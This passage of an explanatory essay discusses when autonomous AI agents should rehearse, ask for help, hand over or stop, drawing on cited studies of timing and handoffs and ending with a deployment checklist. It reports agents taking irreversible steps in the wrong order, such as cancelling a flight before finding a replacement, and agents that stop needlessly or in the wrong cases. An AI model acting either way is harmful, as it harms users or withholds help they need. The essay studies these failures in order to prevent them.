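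Suppose the agent can rehearse an action on a copy of the system, and the rehearsal reveals 80% of catastrophes. The other 20% depend on things the copy leaves out. In the running example, rehearsing reduces the agent's risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.2% and its expected loss from 1.39 to 0.59. It is worthwhile if the rehearsal itself adds less than 0.80 to the loss per request.

Steps that are reversible on their own may not be reversible together. Deleting one of three backups is harmless while the other two exist, but deleting all three one at a time is not. The check therefore has to account for what the agent has already done.

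Agents often get the order of steps wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking agents to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancel the flight first, then find no suitable seat, and leave the user without a flight. The agent should look for the new seat before it cancels anything.

Across 17 models, agents correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would change something and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for a report. They were apparently no more careful when their actions had consequences. A designer therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to notice that a step is irreversible. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) discusses one alternative, which is to withhold whole classes of irreversible operations in advance, according to their risk. This can limit the worst harm even when the agent's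 confidence is unreliable, but it also blocks some safe actions.

### Asking earlier

In a sequence of actions, each step can remove options. Lin and colleagues point out that an advisor can recover the most benefit before the agent commits itself, and may be able to recover less afterwards. The advisor may also be more reliable earlier, as in the example of the driver who took over on ice.

Asking early has a price, because many of the early requests will prove unnecessary. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives a simple rule for handing over. Compared with finishing alone, the agent should hand over when its chance of success is below

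*q* − *γ*/*M* + (cost of the remaining steps)/*M*

where *q* is the advisor's accuracy, *γ* the cost of handing over and *M* the loss from a wrong answer. If *q* is 70% and *γ* is 5% of *M*, the threshold at the end of the task is 65%. Earlier on, continuing for another step can be better than the rule suggests, because the step may reveal whether the agent needs help.

Shaikh treats *q* as constant, which leaves out the advantage of asking while the situation is still familiar to the advisor. Suppose the advisor is right 90% of the time before the agent enters a strange region and 70% of the time inside it. A wrong answer adds a loss of 1, and a request adds 0.05. If the region turns out to be ordinary, the agent alone is right 95% of the time. Asking before entering has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Entering first has an expected loss of 0.05 if the region is ordinary and 0.05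 + 0.30 = 0.35 if the agent has to ask inside. Asking before entering is therefore better if the chance of having to ask inside is above one third.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing by removing essential information from 84 tasks and supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two kinds of missing information and two sets of tasks.

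| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Data source, short tool-use tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Goal, software repairs | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Data source, software repairs | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Early help was best in all four rows. According to the paper's abstract, help after the midpoint is worse than none, but the results for software repairs contradict this, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. On a third set of tasks, which were hard even with full information, timing made no clear difference. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

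The agents did not ask early on their own. In 100 sessions each on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better than these, which date from 2025. The timing experiment also supplied only correct information, so its results show how much less useful good help is when it comes late, but provide little evidence about weak advisors.

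A stronger advisor who takes over late also inherits the agent's mistakes. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model started software repairs and a stronger one finished them. With two Claude models, the cheap one alone solved 60.7% of the tasks and the strong one alone solved 79.2%. When the strong model took over partway with the full record of the work, it solved 69.2% at $1.61 per task. Discarding the work and letting the strong model start again would solve 79.2% at $0.90 per task, including the cost of the discarded work.

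When a stronger GPT model took over from a weaker one, it solved 67.5% of tasks with the full record of the weaker model's work and 79.7% with only the edited files. The weaker model's account of its work seems to have misled the stronger one. An advisor may therefore do better to examine the situation before reading the agent's explanation. Starting again is possible only if the agent has done nothing irreversible.

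Other experiments give less reason to delay the choice of model. In *Handoff Curves*, Matos, Liu and Zhang (2026) ran three Qwen models more than 34,000 times on tool-use and dialogue tasks. In their main comparison, they did not establish any benefit from allowing a later switch over choosing the right model at the start.

In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model hands individual actions to a larger one when it is unsure. On household tasks, its success rate rose from 68% to 81% with help from GPT-5.2, which scored 78% alone. Asking for help at random moments gave 77%, so most of the gain came from having a better advisor, and chance could explain the other four points. The system always uses the larger model's action, which would be dangerous if that model were weak on the steps where the small one is unsure.

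Having more work that doesn't depend on the answer can make it better for an agent to ask sooner. In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent can send a question, continue with that work, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. This model also assumes that every answer is correct.

### Leaving the task alone

If none of these options makes the expected harm acceptable, the designer should not give the agent the task. Someone must have the authority to refuse it, and refusing is usually safest before the work begins. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may leave the patient worse off than if it had never started.

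The designer can often exclude part of a task rather than all of it. A delivery robot might operate in dry weather and stay indoors when roads are icy. This works if the agent can recognize the boundary between allowed and excluded conditions in time, so the designer should set it well short of the dangerous cases.

### Objections to stopping

An agent can avoid every error by never acting. Liu and colleagues guard against this by testing agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should not. An agent that always stops, or never does, scores zero. The best of the 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back correctly on 59.1% of the others, so acting too readily was the more common fault. But Claude Opus 4.7 held back correctly 79.0%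 of the time and acted correctly 76.5% of the time, so a designer should measure both rates.

An agent can also stop in the wrong cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising a confidence threshold lowers the accuracy of the remaining decisions if the decisions it removes are, on average, more accurate than those it keeps. This almost never happened when uncertainty came from missing data. But when people's tastes in films changed over time, confidence based on the number of past ratings was no better at avoiding this problem than stopping at random, because the agent's plentiful data reflected what people used to like.

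Few defaults are safe everywhere, but a default only has to be safer than acting or asking in the situations where the agent uses it. The harder problem is that an agent may be unable to identify a safe default in an unfamiliar situation. Testing can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

Delay can also cause harm. A patient can die while a cautious system waits for a specialist, and if people do the task worse than the agent would, refusing to use the agent also leads to deaths. Designers can weigh these harms against the harms of acting only if someone measures them. An accident normally prompts an investigation, but nobody may notice a patient who would have recovered with earlier treatment. A designer should therefore follow up a sample of the cases in which the agent stopped.

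### A checklist for deployed systems

If nobody can answer the first four questions, the system shouldn't be able to take irreversible actions on its own.

1. How often do the agent and the advisor each make catastrophic errors on the cases the agent sends?
2. What does the agent do when it trusts neither answer, and where could that action cause harm?
3. Does the default still work if the advisor, the network and many other agents fail at the same time?
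4. Which irreversible actions can the agent take without a check that it can't bypass?
5. What does stopping cost, including harm from delay, and is that less than the expected cost of acting or asking?
6. How long may the agent wait, and what does it do when that time runs out?
7. Does the agent ask while the advisor still has a safe action available, and have testers started the advisor from situations the agent created?
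8. On recent cases that nobody used to set the thresholds, does the agent make more errors where it would have stopped than where it goes ahead?
9. Do the tests count both harmful actions and needless stops?
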